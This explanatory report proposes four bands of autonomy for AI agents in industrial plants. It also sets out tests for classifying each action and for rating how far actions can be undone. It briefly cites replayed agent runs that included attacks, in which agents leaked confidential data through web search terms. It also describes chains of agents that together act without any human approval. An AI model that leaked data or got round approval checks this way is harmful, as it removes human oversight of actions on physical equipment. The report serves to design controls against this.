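# Levels of autonomy for AI agents in industrial operations: setting and keeping limits on what an agent may do

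## AI agents in industrial operations and the four bands of autonomy

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can call tools or other systems. Companies that run plants, power networks and mines have started to give agents work ranging from watching sensor data to rescheduling repairs and changing equipment settings. Levels of autonomy are one way to govern that work. The company defines a few grades of authority, or bands, and sets a maximum band for each job it gives an agent (each use case). The agent may not exceed that band, however capable it is. A simple version has four bands: Observe, Recommend, Decide and Act.

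### Agents and control loops

Much of an industrial plant already runs without a person at the controls. For example, the controller on a pump that feeds a cooling circuit repeatedly reads the flow, compares it with a target and speeds the motor up or slows it down. This is a control loop. An engineer wrote its rule in advance, and anyone who has the rule and the readings can work out what the motor will do next.

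Many plants add a separate layer for emergencies, the safety instrumented system. *Safety Instrumented System*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a system of sensors, logic solvers (devices that compare readings with limits) and final control elements (such as valves and breakers) that takes a process to a safe state when predetermined conditions are violated. On the cooling pump, such a system might cut power to the motor when the pressure passes a set limit, whatever the ordinary controller is doing.

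Both of these act without anyone's approval, so something else must set an agent apart. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the country's reactors, distinguishes automation from autonomy by how a system's actions are determined. A footnote in the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 defines automation as taking action on a specific task "according to pre-defined, prescriptive rules", as a reactor protection system does when readings exceed their limits. In an autonomous system, when the system acts and what it does both result from training an algorithm on data about the system. An engineer can check automation by reading its rules, but has to judge an autonomous system largely by how it performs because it has no such rules to read.

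The NRC's wording suits a model that engineers train on a plant's own readings. It is a poorer fit for agents built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, point out that general-purpose agents learn mainly from general material and lack specialised knowledge of industrial processes. LLMs also do not always give the same response to the same input, because engineers usually build randomness into their output. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, note this in guidance on AI in industrial systems, which they published in December 2025 with partners in five other countries.

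If the cooling pump starts to vibrate, the control loop only keeps the flow on target. An agent with the goal of keeping the pumps available could pull the last month's vibration readings, look up when a fitter last changed the bearing, check the store for a spare, find a gap in the production schedule and draft a work order, the record that authorises and describes a maintenance job. Nobody has to specify that sequence beforehand, and a different fault could lead to a different one. Many industrial agents do not yet work this way. Ren and colleagues describe current industrial use as early and often tied to predefined workflows.

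### The layers of a plant

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. In its 2023 guide to OT security, NIST lists industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems as examples. According to the guide, OT needs its own treatment because its logic directly affects the physical world, so a fault can injure people, damage the environment or stop production.

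Engineers commonly sort a plant's systems with the Purdue model, a hierarchy with the devices that touch the process at the bottom and the business networks at the top. Every level holds some record of the cooling pump.

| Purdue level | What sits there | On the cooling pump | AI uses that CISA and ASD's ACSC list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Vibration sensor, motor | Source of data for training models and for spotting deviations |
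| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | The loop that holds the flow on target | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory systems | Control-room software and operator screens | The vibration alarm | Early signs of equipment faults, with alerts to operators |
| 3: site-wide systems | Production management software; historians, which store process data over time | Years of vibration readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
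| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT systems | Work orders, spare parts, purchasing | Agents and LLMs that improve workflows; analysis of OT and IT data together |

According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models, which learn from past readings to forecast events such as a bearing failure, typically run at levels 0 to 3. LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data that the plant has exported from its OT network. The agencies' list includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how many plants have installed each technology. It is consistent with James Alan Miller's account for the trade publisher TechTarget that agents in industry today mostly coordinate the work around machines, such as which technician to send, which part to order or which record to check, and seldom control the machines themselves.

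An agent's Purdue level can understate its risk, though, because it doesn't show what the agent has authority to do. An agent on the business network with no connection to any controller can still affect the pump by issuing work orders. If it issues one for the wrong machine, a fitter may isolate and dismantle a healthy pump while the faulty one keeps running.

### How widely firms use agents

Large companies are adopting agents quickly, but mostly away from the factory floor. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. At organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry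 Value, Not Hype* gives figures by function from the same survey: 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing, the lowest of any function. McKinsey calculated these shares over the full sample, which includes banks, insurers and professional-services firms, so the 3% probably understates use among manufacturers.

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Energy, Resources, and Industrials Industry* (2026) covers heavy industry more directly, though its data are older. Deloitte surveyed 591 business and IT leaders in August and September 2025. A fifth said their organisations used agents at least moderately, and 71% expected to within two years. Only a quarter said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Both surveys rely on what managers report about their own firms, and Deloitte chose people directly involved in AI projects, who may see more AI use than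 their colleagues do. Small firms are much further behind. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that 16% of businesses use AI and that 7% of those use agents, or about 1% of all businesses.

Deloitte advises these firms to set explicit limits on what agents may do. Its examples include automated work orders, changes to equipment set-points and decisions to shut down production. Bands are one way to write down such limits.

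### The four bands

The names come from a company blog post, Aufait Technologies' *Are Enterprises Ready for Autonomous Work in the Industry 4.0 Phase?*, and so does the idea of giving every use case an explicit maximum band tied to risk, regulation and reversibility. The post supplies a vocabulary and reports no trial of the scheme. Applied to the vibrating pump, the bands work like this:

- Observe: the agent monitors, flags and records, and proposes nothing. It logs that vibration at the pump's bearing has doubled in ten days and puts a flag on the shift engineer's screen.
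- Recommend: the agent proposes options with reasons, and a person chooses and carries out. It suggests changing the bearing at Thursday's planned stop, running the pump more slowly and checking again in a week, or switching to the standby pump now. The maintenance planner picks Thursday and writes the work order.
- Decide: the agent selects one action within a set policy, and nothing happens until a person carries it out or releases it. The policy allows bearing changes at planned stops when the store holds a spare. The agent picks Thursday and fills in the work order, which waits until the planner releases it.
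- Act: the agent selects and carries out the action itself within fixed limits. It issues the work order for Thursday, reserves the bearing and books the fitter, and the planner can read about it afterwards.

The repair may well be the same in every band, but the bands differ when the agent is wrong. If the sensor is faulty and the bearing is fine, the planner has a chance to notice before a fitter takes the pump apart, except at Act, where the job goes ahead unless someone happens to step in. It is unclear how good that chance is at Decide, where a busy person is given a finished work order and a release button. Reviewers will need sharper tests than these one-sentence definitions to distinguish Decide from the bands on either side.

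### Why "autonomous" is too coarse a label

One vendor could truthfully sell an "autonomous maintenance agent" that drafts work orders for a planner, and another could use the same words for one that issues them overnight. The buyer can't tell from the label which step is left to a person. Miller's list of questions for buyers starts with whether the agent is recommending, routing, monitoring or acting, then asks what it can do without approval. The NRC met the same difficulty in its own field. It notes that many uses of AI support human decisions without replacing them, and it set out its own graded scale because higher autonomy may call for closer regulatory scrutiny.

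The label also covers the whole agent, even though its actions carry different risks. One maintenance agent might be able to book a fitter, slow the pump down and propose a new limit for the safety instrumented system. Booking the wrong fitter wastes an afternoon, while a wrong safety limit can go unnoticed until the plant needs it. A company that has to call the whole agent autonomous or not autonomous will either let it propose safety limits or stop it from booking fitters. Bands avoid this problem because they apply to single actions, so the same agent can have Act for bookings, Recommend for pump speed and Observe for anything that concerns the safety system.

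### Bands as limits on permission

Ren and colleagues sort industrial agents into five levels of capability, from tool assistance to self-evolution, and an agent at a higher level can do more. A band instead describes what the company allows an agent to do, so a higher band isn't necessarily a goal, though people often treat numbered scales that way. Suppose an agent diagnoses bearing faults equally well on two identical pumps. The first pump has an installed standby, and the second is the only source of cooling for a reactor vessel. A company could sensibly give the agent Act for routine bearing jobs on the first pump and keep it at Recommend on the second for as long as the plant runs, because a mistake on the second would have worse consequences.

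An agent still has to be competent. One that often misreads vibration data should not issue work orders for any pump. But good diagnosis alone is not enough to justify the Act band, because a better model does not make a lost batch recoverable or change what a regulator requires.

Some companies already allow agents to do less in production than they have seen them do in experiments. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about agents in software engineering. The practices in production were at levels 1 to 3 of a six-level maturity scale, while people at four companies described experiments that went further. The researchers call this a verification gap because the firms lacked the information and the qualification procedures to show that the more capable systems were fit for use. The sample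 is small and the agents worked on software, so the finding does not transfer directly to pumps, where a failed test can break equipment.

Aufait Technologies is less clear on this point. Its post suggests that a maintenance scheduling agent may reach Act, while a regulatory reporting agent "may stay at 'Recommend' for a long time", which makes Recommend sound like a temporary stage. The company gives no argument for either placement. An agent's maximum band can also be permanent, or it can be lowered.

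To set a maximum band of autonomy, a company must first define the bands tightly enough that two reviewers put the same action in the same band. It then rates each action by how far anyone can undo it, what the law allows and how much harm a mistake could do. It needs these ratings to set the maximum for reasons other than enthusiasm or fear. It then enforces the maximum through access rights and software checks that stop the agent at its limit, and through human review that catches errors. The records from enforcement provide evidence for raising or lowering the maximum.

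## Defining the bands so that reviewers agree

Two engineers can read the same one-sentence definitions and still disagree about a real agent. Suppose an agent drafts a work order for the cooling pump and issues it at six in the evening unless the planner cancels it. One engineer might call that Decide because the planner could have stopped the order, while the other might call it Act because the agent issued the order itself. They can't settle this by looking up a standard meaning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that the field has no standard way to classify how autonomous an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, write that researchers still disagree about what counts as an agent at all.

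A company therefore has to write its own tests. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who all work for the oil company ExxonMobil, want criteria clear enough for different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, because the result may affect approvals, controls and accountability. They advise against tying levels to particular models or benchmarks, which go out of date, and prefer criteria that a reviewer can observe from outside, such as who has the authority to decide.

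### Four questions about each action

Reviewers first have to agree on what they are rating. A workable unit is the smallest step that a person could sensibly approve or refuse on its own. Reserving a bearing, booking a fitter and issuing a work order are separate actions, while "looking after the pumps" is a job made up of many. For each action, reviewers ask:

- Who selects it?
- Who authorises it?
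- Who carries it out?
- What happens if no person responds?

| Band | Who selects the action | Who authorises it | Who carries it out | If no person responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | A person, with no proposal from the agent | A person | A person | The flag stays on the screen and in the log |
| Recommend | A person, who can take or ignore the agent's options | A person | A person | The proposal waits or lapses |
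| Decide | The agent, within a set policy | A person, for each action | A person, or the agent after release | The action waits |
| Act | The agent, within fixed limits | The company, in advance, by setting the limits | The agent | The action goes ahead |

The last column separates Act from the bands below it. Reviewers can imagine that everyone has left the control room and ask whether the pump would still get a work order. If so, the agent is at Act. Otherwise, they check whether the agent picked the action (Decide), offered options (Recommend) or proposed nothing (Observe).

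Who carries out the action rarely determines the band, because at Decide either the person or the agent can do it. Reviewers still need to answer this question to establish whether the agent needs permission to write to the maintenance system. When the answers to different questions point to different bands, the safe rule is to choose the highest.

### Hard cases

Many products show the planner a work order the agent has finished, with an "approve" button, and issue the order after the click. This is Decide, because the order stays in the queue until the planner approves it. The classification doesn't show whether the planner reads the order. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, warn that people who have lost interest in a task may approve actions carelessly. They also argue that an agent that needs one simple approval can carry much the same risk as an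 agent that needs none. That risk is a reason to check the quality of reviews at Decide, but the band should stay the same, because two reviewers can easily agree on whether a release step exists but could argue at length about how attentive the planner is.

The planner must be able to see each action that a click approves. If the planner approves a weekly plan on Monday and the agent adds three work orders on Wednesday, the agent issued those three in the Act band, because nobody authorised them. If the planner ticks an "always allow" box, the same is true of every later order.

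Some agents ask for approval only when they are unsure. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish checkpoints, where the agent pauses at a predetermined step whatever its confidence, from escalation, where the agent judges when to stop and ask. Only a checkpoint keeps an action in the Decide band. An agent that asks the planner about one order in five issues the other four without the planner's review, and it could be confidently wrong about any of them, so it belongs in the Act band.

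The engineers' dispute about the six o'clock order has the same answer. An agent that proceeds unless someone objects within 30 minutes is at Act, because it treats silence as consent. If the planner is at lunch, or the notice goes to a colleague who has left the company, the fitter still takes the pump apart. The delay is a useful limit on an Act permission, but it doesn't turn the permission into Decide. To do that, the company would have to make the order expire after 30 minutes unless someone releases it.

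A harder case is a recommendation that staff always follow. The agent offers three dates for the bearing change, and the planner has taken the top one 200 times in a row. The band is still Recommend, since the planner can pick another date and nothing happens until they write the order. But the agent has much more influence than the band suggests. Zheng and colleagues note that bad advice from advice-only agents can indirectly degrade human decisions. Perfect acceptance could mean that the agent is very good or that the planner has stopped checking, and reviewers can't tell which from the count alone. They should keep the band and record the acceptance rate beside it.

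The same recommendation would belong in a higher band if the plant used it differently. If a procedure requires the planner to take the top date, the agent is making the selection and the band is Decide. If software copies the top date into the schedule overnight, the band is Act.

The form of the agent's request often helps reviewers tell Recommend from Decide. Feng and colleagues describe one research agent, with the same model and tools, at several levels of autonomy. At one level the agent asks what the user wants from a report, and at the next it picks a format itself and asks only for confirmation. For the pump, the agent would ask "Which of these dates suits you?" at the lower level and "Can you confirm Thursday?" at the higher one.

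Sometimes a person selects the action and the agent only carries it out, as when an operator types "slow the pump to 80%" and the agent changes the speed. None of the one-sentence definitions fits this case neatly, because the agent controls the equipment but doesn't choose the action. Taking the highest band that the answers point to gives Decide, which is sensible because the agent needs the same access to the equipment as any agent that executes after release. This classification applies only if the instruction names the action. If the operator types "keep the vibration down", the agent chooses between slowing the pump and switching to the standby, and whatever it does without a further release is Act.

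Several agents can also complete an action together while each appears to stay in a low band. One agent flags the vibration, a second reads the flag and proposes a bearing change, a third turns the top proposal into a work order and sends it for release, and a fourth releases any order that matches the policy. The forms on file for the first three agents could list their bands as Observe, Recommend and Decide, but the chain as a whole is at Act because no person handled the order.

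Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as a human or another AI, so this arrangement could count as supervised under their definitions. That is reasonable for describing software in general, but a company that uses bands to keep people in control should count only people as authorisers. Safin and Balta likewise treat handing a person's sub-task to another agent as an increase in effective autonomy. Zheng and colleagues assess a multi-agent system as a whole, and gave one of their own systems a higher rating than any of its component agents.

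To find such chains, reviewers have to trace an action from the sensor reading to the physical change or commitment and look for a person with the power to stop it. They should include conventional software in the trace. If an ordinary control loop slows the pump whenever the agent raises a flag, raising the flag counts as Act, even though the agent has no connection to the motor.

### Measuring agreement

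A company can test its wording before relying on it. Two reviewers rate the same list of actions separately and then compare. Suppose they rate 50 actions and agree on 42, or 84%. That sounds high, but if each of them put 70% of the actions in Observe and 10% in each of the other bands, they would agree on 52% by chance alone (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

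(0.84 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.67

The eight disagreements are more useful than the score. Any that involve Act should come first, because if the reviewer who chose the lower band is wrong, the company believes a person is checking an action when nobody is. Zheng and colleagues aim for consistency, but they have not yet reported how consistently reviewers apply their levels. They list the variation in reviewers' judgments as future work.

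### Where the idea of levels comes from

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) examines how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' arms and sensors. Fully autonomous robots for such work did not exist, so the practical question was how to divide a job between an operator and a computer. They defined ten levels, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it all and choosing whether to tell anyone.

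The boundary between Decide and Act falls between levels 5 and 6 of that list. At level 5 the computer carries out its chosen action if the person approves. At level 6 it informs the person in time for them to stop the action. The dispute about whether silence counts as consent is therefore nearly 50 years old. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the computer tells the person afterwards, which the four bands don't cover. A company that grants Act should therefore specify separately what the agent has to report and to whom.

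The ten levels concern choosing and doing, and have little to offer on watching. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed this by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The bands line up with the stages like this:

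| Stage | Observe | Recommend | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Analysing it | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Selecting a decision | Person | Person, from the agent's options | Agent | Agent |
| Implementing it | Person | Person | Person, or agent after release | Agent |

The four bands don't match the four stages one to one. The Observe band covers both acquiring and analysing information, which can give an agent very different amounts of influence. An agent that logs every vibration reading leaves the diagnosis to the engineer, while one that hides readings it classes as noise limits which faults the engineer considers, even though both are in the lowest band. Reviewers should therefore note any filtering separately.

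Recommend and Decide both concern the selection stage, but differ in how much of the selection the person keeps. Authorisation has no stage of its own, so an agent that waits for a person to click to approve and one that waits 30 minutes for an objection may do identical work at every stage, even though the first is at Decide and the second is at Act.

Bands also build on one another, so an agent at Act normally does everything that an agent at Decide does. Stages, however, are independent, so a designer can automate implementation and leave selection to a person. The case of the operator who orders the pump down to 80% fits the bands poorly because it divides the work this way.

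### Current scales side by side

Several groups have published scales for AI that resemble the bands. The closest is in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026), which describes a prototype for remote mine operations at Eramet. The prototype's agents have three settings: suggestion, approval and automatic. The table compares this scale with four others.

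| Scale | Levels, lowest to highest | Nearest bands | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 0 AI not used; 1 insight; 2 collaboration; 3 operation; 4 fully autonomous | 1: possibly any; 2: Recommend; 3: Decide or Act; 4: Act | Whether the AI could affect plant safety, security or control | Whether a person releases each operation at Level 3 |
| Feng and colleagues | The user as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer | Operator: Recommend or Decide; middle levels: mixed; observer: Act | How a person can steer, edit or take over the work | How much damage an action could do |
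| Safin and Balta | The same five roles, plus five levels of reach | Reach has no matching band | What the agent can read and write, and what it costs to undo | Direct control of physical equipment |
| Zheng and colleagues | A1 hands on; A2 instructions on; A3 eyes on; A4 mind on; A5 mind off | A2: Recommend; A3: Decide or Act; A4 and A5: Act | How far authority and accountability shift | Whether a person saw an A3 action beforehand |
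| Guerin and colleagues | Suggestion; approval; automatic | Recommend; Decide; Act | A setting for each agent and class of scenario | A setting for watching only |

The levels are not interchangeable, even where their names or numbers look alike. The NRC's Levels 1 and 2 differ in consequences as well as in the human role. Level 1 covers business process automation that would not affect plant safety, security or control. An agent that orders office supplies for a nuclear plant without approval could therefore be at Level 1, although its band is Act. This suits a safety regulator, which needs to find the systems that could affect a reactor, but it is less useful to a plant manager who wants to know which orders go out without anyone seeing them. The NRC calls its levels notional.

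Feng and colleagues rank agents by how little the user is involved, and specify the controls each level must have. For example, a collaborator needs a way to hand work back and forth with the agent, and an observer needs an emergency off-switch. The bands lack this detail, but a company can borrow it. The Decide band, for instance, covers both a planner who can edit a draft order and one who can only accept or reject it, although the first is in a better position.

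Their approver level spans two bands, however, because the user can specify in advance which actions need approval and the agent carries out the rest alone. Reviewers would put the specified actions at Decide and the others at Act.

The word "observer" is particularly confusing because in this scale it describes the person. A user who is an observer has an agent at the highest level of autonomy, whereas an agent at Observe has the least authority of any band. Safin and Balta adapted the same five roles, but their observer can intervene, while Feng and colleagues' observer can only switch the agent off. Two reviewers who each wrote "Level 5, observer" on a form could therefore mean different things.

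Safin and Balta's second scale, which they call agency, measures an agent's reach. At the lowest level, the agent can only reason about the text it receives. Higher levels add safe local tools, then reading from outside systems, then writing drafts and other records that are easy to undo. At the highest level, the agent makes commitments that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. One of their example agents continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard. It runs at full or nearly full autonomy, but it can only read outside sources and can't change any official record. Under the bands, this agent would be at Observe.

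The band for an agent's current action doesn't show what else its access would let it do, so a separate measure of reach is useful. Safin and Balta take their worked examples from the public sector, so a company would have to add levels for set-points, valves and breakers.

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil separate permission from capability, which they grade from C1 to C5. The permission level A3 lets an agent carry out a multi-step task if a person approves the actions, if the agent's last step is reversible, or if there is another way to limit the harm. A planner therefore can't tell from "A3" whether they will see a work order before the fitter does, whereas the bands defined here distinguish those cases.

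The ExxonMobil scale makes finer distinctions at the top. At A4 people set the goals and constraints for an open-ended workflow, and at A5 they set only the policies. Under the four bands, an agent that reserves bearings and an agent that runs a whole supply chain both fall in the Act band. The company has to express the difference in the fixed limits, and an Act permission without written limits means very little.

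Guerin and colleagues' settings are almost the same as the top three bands. On the automatic setting, an agent may take only reversible actions that the company has authorised in advance. A working prototype of these settings runs in a test environment at an active Eramet site with a few users. Its independent health and safety checks are not yet active, so they can't catch an action that someone has classified wrongly. For now, the setting alone determines whether a safety-critical action goes to a person. The team has run no controlled evaluation of safety or performance, so it is too early to say how well the settings work.

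### The objection to a single ladder

Some researchers think levels of autonomy are a mistake altogether. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense abandon the debate over how to define them. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) quotes that report's reasoning and extends it.

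The task force complained that people had turned a description into a development plan, assuming that a vehicle operates at one level and that each higher level is the next milestone. In a real mission, many functions run at once and change over time, and each can divide the work differently between person and computer. A single number for the vehicle hides these differences. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The task force proposed replacing levels with a framework of three facets. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) lists one of them as the scope of control at different "cognitive echelons".

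Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels of autonomy don't always form an order. A single scale from "less autonomous" to "more autonomous" mixes up a machine's ability to manage without help and its freedom to do so. The early Mars rovers were good at managing without help but had little freedom, because failure would have been so expensive that NASA engineers controlled them closely. A machine can also have a great deal of freedom and little competence.

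Assigning a band to each action answers much of this, because it is the kind of function-by-function division the task force described. Bands are limits on permission, not measures of competence or milestones to reach. They are ordered only by how far an action can proceed without a person, so a higher band isn't always more dangerous. For example, hiding a critical alarm at Observe can do more harm than booking the wrong fitter at Act.

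The right band for an action can change with conditions. Slowing the pump may be routine in steady running but risky during start-up, while the reactor vessel is heating up. Reviewers can handle this by writing the condition into the action, so that "slow the pump during steady running" and "slow the pump during start-up" get separate bands. This makes the list longer, and someone has to make sure the agent can tell the two conditions apart.

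Per-action bands don't answer the part of the objection about how people's work fits together. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that giving a task to a machine changes the work that remains, so designers can't simply swap a machine for a person. A list of bands can look reasonable line by line and still leave somebody with an impossible job. If four agents at Decide each send the same planner 30 work orders in an eight-hour shift, the planner has to release one every four minutes and do nothing else. Reviewers will only notice this if they also sort the list by person and add up what each person has to authorise.

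## Rating how far each action can be undone

A band shows whether a person can stop an action before it happens. Reviewers also need to know how far anyone can undo it afterwards, because a late check is useful only if people can still prevent or reverse some of the harm.

They can start from the list of actions they drew up for the bands, but they will often have to split it further, because one function in a maintenance system can make some changes that are much harder to undo than others. "Edit work order" covers both correcting the wording of a draft, which anyone can change back, and changing the pump number on an order that a fitter is already working from.

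*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates each software tool that an agent calls by the tool's broadest effect, and gives a less severe rating only to a narrowly described form of request. Any request that the classifier does not recognise counts as irreversible. A plant can likewise rate "edit work order" by the worst possible edit and give a less severe rating only to "change the description in an unreleased draft".

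### The record and the consequence

Each action has to be rated by how far its effect on the equipment can be undone, even if the software can reverse the entry, as most business software can. If the agent issues a work order for the wrong pump, the planner can cancel it, and the maintenance system will show no open job. But if the fitter has already taken the pump apart, it will still be in pieces.

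Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo its actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own state (its context, beliefs and accumulated information) from the changes its actions have made to the world. If a company restores a faulty agent from yesterday's backup, the agent loses its record of the bearing it ordered this morning. The bearing is still on its way, and the agent may well order another.

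In physical operations, the effects of an action can be much harder to reverse than the record of it. Zheng and colleagues count an agent's changes to a source-code repository as reversible, but not its control commands to an industrial chemical process.

Approval doesn't make an action easier to undo, so reviewers should not accept "a person approved it" as a reason for a better reversibility rating. Safin and Balta point out that whether a person must approve an action depends on how the company designs its oversight, while whether anyone can undo it depends on what the tool does and what a rollback takes in practice. A careful approver makes a mistake less likely, but if the plant manager signs off the wrong bearing, a fitter needs just as long to remove it as if nobody had signed.

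Reviewers should write down which consequence they are rating, because even specialists can rate the same action differently when they have different consequences in mind. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent at a public body sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. They treat the email as reversible and note that the people who receive it provide a natural way to correct errors. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which describes software that controls when agents' actions take effect, classes emails as irreversible. Both ratings can be right. If a routine invoice goes to the wrong department, someone forwards it and little is lost, but forwarding a misdirected medical file doesn't undo the disclosure.

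### A test with a clock and a budget

*POLAR* (2026) gives the definition from classical planning, a branch of AI, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. This definition doesn't account for time or money, but a sequence that restores the right temperature after the batch has spoiled is no use to a plant.

The test below adds both. It is a synthesis for use with the four bands and not a published standard, and nobody has yet tried it in a plant. An action is reversible if it meets two conditions:

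- time to detect the error + time to decide + time to undo < undo window
- cost of undoing < a sum the company has stated in advance

The undo window is the time between the action and the first harm or commitment that nobody can withdraw. Detection time runs from the action until a person or an alarm detects the error. Decision time includes finding someone with the authority to act. The time to undo runs until the consequence has gone, which can be long after someone presses "cancel". The cost covers fees, labour and lost production.

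Suppose the agent orders a spare bearing at 6 pm. The supplier ships it after 24 hours, and from then on the company has to pay for it, so the undo window is 24 hours. A buyer reviews the agent's orders at 8 every morning, takes up to an hour to decide and needs ten minutes to cancel. The order can therefore be cancelled within 15 hours and 10 minutes, which is inside the window. The $20 cancellation fee is also below the company's $100 limit, so the order is reversible.

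If the buyer reviews orders only on Mondays at 8 am, an order placed at 6 pm on a Monday waits 158 hours for review. By then the bearing will have shipped days earlier, and the order can no longer be undone, even though the agent, the part and the supplier haven't changed.

Even with daily review, if the agent places an order at 8:05 am, just after the buyer has finished reviewing, the buyer won't see it for almost 24 hours, and it will ship before the buyer can cancel it. The company could allow the agent to place orders only in the evening, or add a second review in the afternoon.

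In the second example, an agent sets a reactor's temperature too high. An operator could reset it in seconds, but harm follows after 10 minutes and the staff take 15 minutes to detect the error. The action fails the test because detection alone takes too long, so a faster reset would make no difference.

An alarm that detects the error after 4 minutes would help but might not be enough. If the operator then takes 2 minutes to decide and the reactor stays too hot for 5 minutes after the reset, the total is 11 minutes. An automatic reset would remove the decision time and reduce the total to 9 minutes. The company could also limit the agent to smaller changes, so that harm takes longer to develop.

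Reviewers should base these times on bad conditions. A team that detects errors within two hours on average may take 60 hours over a weekend, when the agent is still running. The rating also depends on staffing and alarms, so reviewers should record both and repeat the test if the company changes either.

Errors that nobody would notice fail the test because they have no detection time. Zheng and colleagues describe an ExxonMobil agent that repairs gaps in drilling data. They consider its repairs reversible and its outputs easy to check independently, but they keep a human supervisor, partly because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data without anyone noticing. Under the test, a repair counts as reversible only if someone or something checks it in time.

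### Four classes and the bands they support

The test divides actions into those the company can undo and those it can't, but each group contains one further distinction that affects the band.

| Class | Meaning | Example at the pump | Highest band it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside effect | Nothing changes outside the agent's own workspace | Reading a month of vibration data | Act |
| Cheap to undo | The action meets both conditions of the test | Reserving a bearing in the store | Act, with a notice to whoever reviews it |
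| Compensation only | A further action makes up for the error, at a known cost | Hiring a crane that has a cancellation fee | Decide, or Act within a capped budget |
| Permanent | Nothing restores the earlier state or makes up for its loss | Scrapping a failed bearing before anyone has examined it | Decide if a reviewer can check the action independently; otherwise Recommend |

These are the highest bands that reversibility alone can justify, and possible harm or the law may lower them.

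An action with no outside effect leaves nothing to undo, so there is little reason to require a person's approval. But it can be hard to tell whether an action belongs in this class. A web search, for example, can send confidential data out of the company in its search terms. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public test suites, some of which included attacks on the agent. A rule that required approval before any write would have stopped the agent at 18 of the 29 harmful actions they could identify. Their own rule, which also requires approval for web requests once the agent has read data, covered all 29 and added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 extra cases depended on treating web requests as possible leaks. The replay could not show what an agent would have done after a refusal, but the result is a good reason to check web access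 before rating it as lowest-risk.

The argument for Act is that when an action is easy to undo, a check afterwards can still prevent the harm. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a similar policy, in which the agent acts and then notifies someone. Without the notice, detection may take longer than the reviewers assumed.

Compensation costs something each time, so a person should normally decide whether the action is worth that risk. Where the cost is known and small, the company can make this decision once by setting a budget, which Waghmare and Sufi also allow. If cancelling a crane costs $300, the company could let the agent book cranes alone as long as cancelling all its open bookings would cost no more than $600.

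A check on a permanent action is useful only if it comes before the action. Decide provides that check, but only if the reviewer has something other than the agent's own account to check against. Zheng and colleagues describe a second ExxonMobil system, which helps engineers with about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. The system could do more, but the company limits it to an advisory role, the equivalent of Recommend. There is no external ground truth for its outputs, and its errors could be permanent. For example, nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

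Waghmare and Sufi add a class, "hard to recover", between compensation and permanent. It includes every change to physical state, and under their policy the agent must ask a person about each one. That would rule out Act even for a small change in pump speed. A plant that has measured how its pump responds can reasonably be more permissive, but otherwise their stricter rule is the better default.

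### Compensating transactions

The idea of compensation comes from databases. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. Long transactions hold on to database resources and delay shorter ones. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed writing a long transaction as a sequence of smaller ones, so that other work can run in between. The database then guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions run to amend the completed part.

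An agent that plans a bearing change might reserve the bearing, hire a crane and then try to book a fitter. If no fitter is free, the system works backwards, cancelling the crane and then releasing the bearing. This amends the earlier actions rather than fully undoing them, because the crane firm keeps its fee and another job may have gone without the bearing in the meantime.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that each compensation is itself an action, with its own permissions, dependencies and ways to fail. For example, an agent that is allowed to hire a crane may not be allowed to cancel the hire. Reviewers should list the cancellation and rate it like any other action.

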